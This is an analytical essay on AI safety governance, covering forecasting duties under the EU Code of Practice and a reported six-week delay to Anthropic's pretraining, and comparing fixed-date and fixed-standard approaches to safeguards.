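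On 10 November, the company declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Its goals for investigating attacks and for recording AI development were not due until 1 January, seven weeks later. If the future models that prompted the declaration arrive in the spring, meeting those goals on 1 January will be soon enough.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires such forecasts from developers that sign its safety chapter. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the chapter divide each serious risk into tiers and describe the safeguards that each tier needs. They must also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability for each date, and they must explain their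 assumptions and how uncertain the estimate is.

Probabilities are more useful here than a single date. Suppose a developer sees a 25 per cent chance that its models will reach the next tier within 12 months, a 50 per cent chance within 18 and a 75 per cent chance within 24. If it published only its central estimate of 18 months, it could plan to finish its safeguards by then, meet that date, and still face a 50 per cent chance that its models had reached the tier first. To have a 75 per cent chance of finishing the safeguards first, it would need to finish them within 12 months.

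The Code doesn't require the developer to choose any particular odds. It also doesn't guarantee that outsiders can compare the forecasts with events. Signatories give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only if those are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could still check the forecasts against events, and it would see forecasts from several companies about similar risks.

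### A fixed date or a fixed standard

Under the Roadmap, Anthropic fixes a date for safety work and continues developing AI whether or not the work is done by then. For its next model, whose delay was announced on 30 November 2026, the company has instead fixed a standard and is delaying the model until it meets that standard.

Press accounts differed on what Anthropic had delayed. The summary of CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a delayed release, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* led with a pause in general releases. Amodei's essay is clearer. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic moved pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic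 wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

Anthropic has separately put off the general release of some frontier models until it is better at detecting and preventing misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Smaller research projects continue.

The next table shows how the two approaches respond to a wrong forecast. A company expects its safeguards to take six weeks, with a standard deviation of four weeks. Under a fixed date, it starts training after six weeks even if the safeguards aren't ready, whereas under a fixed standard it waits for them if they are late.

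| Average time the safeguards really need | Fixed date: chance they are ready when training starts | Fixed standard: average wait beyond six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks, as forecast | 50% | 1.6 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 16% | 4.3 weeks |
| 14 weeks | 2% | 8.0 weeks |

When safeguards take longer than forecast, a company working to a fixed date goes ahead with the model and leaves the public less protected, while a company held to a fixed standard loses time. That delay gives the company a strong reason to finish the safeguards quickly, and an equally strong reason to decide that unfinished safeguards are good enough. In January, Anthropic itself will decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

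In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The stated months are also vague, since a six-week delay from November to January could start anywhere from 20 to 30 November and end anywhere from 1 to 11 January. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic might have recently pretrained other models and already planned to spend those weeks refining them. If so, Anthropic would have given up little by delaying.

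Some outside evidence suggests that the delay is real. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October had already mentioned postponing pretraining "for more than a month". It accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The filing also makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for the essay, although it means that part of the November announcement was already public.

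Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model*, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. If investors tolerate a six-week delay, Anthropic should find it easier to extend it in January than Karnofsky feared when he argued that a long pause would mostly help rivals. The same reasoning does not apply to a delay of a year.

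The time needed to meet the standard depends on how strict it is. Amodei believes the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks very small risks would require many years of slower development and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is too short. Both could be right about January, since one more model may need much less protection than superintelligence would. They disagree about how long the later waits would have to be, and Anthropic has so far committed only to this one.
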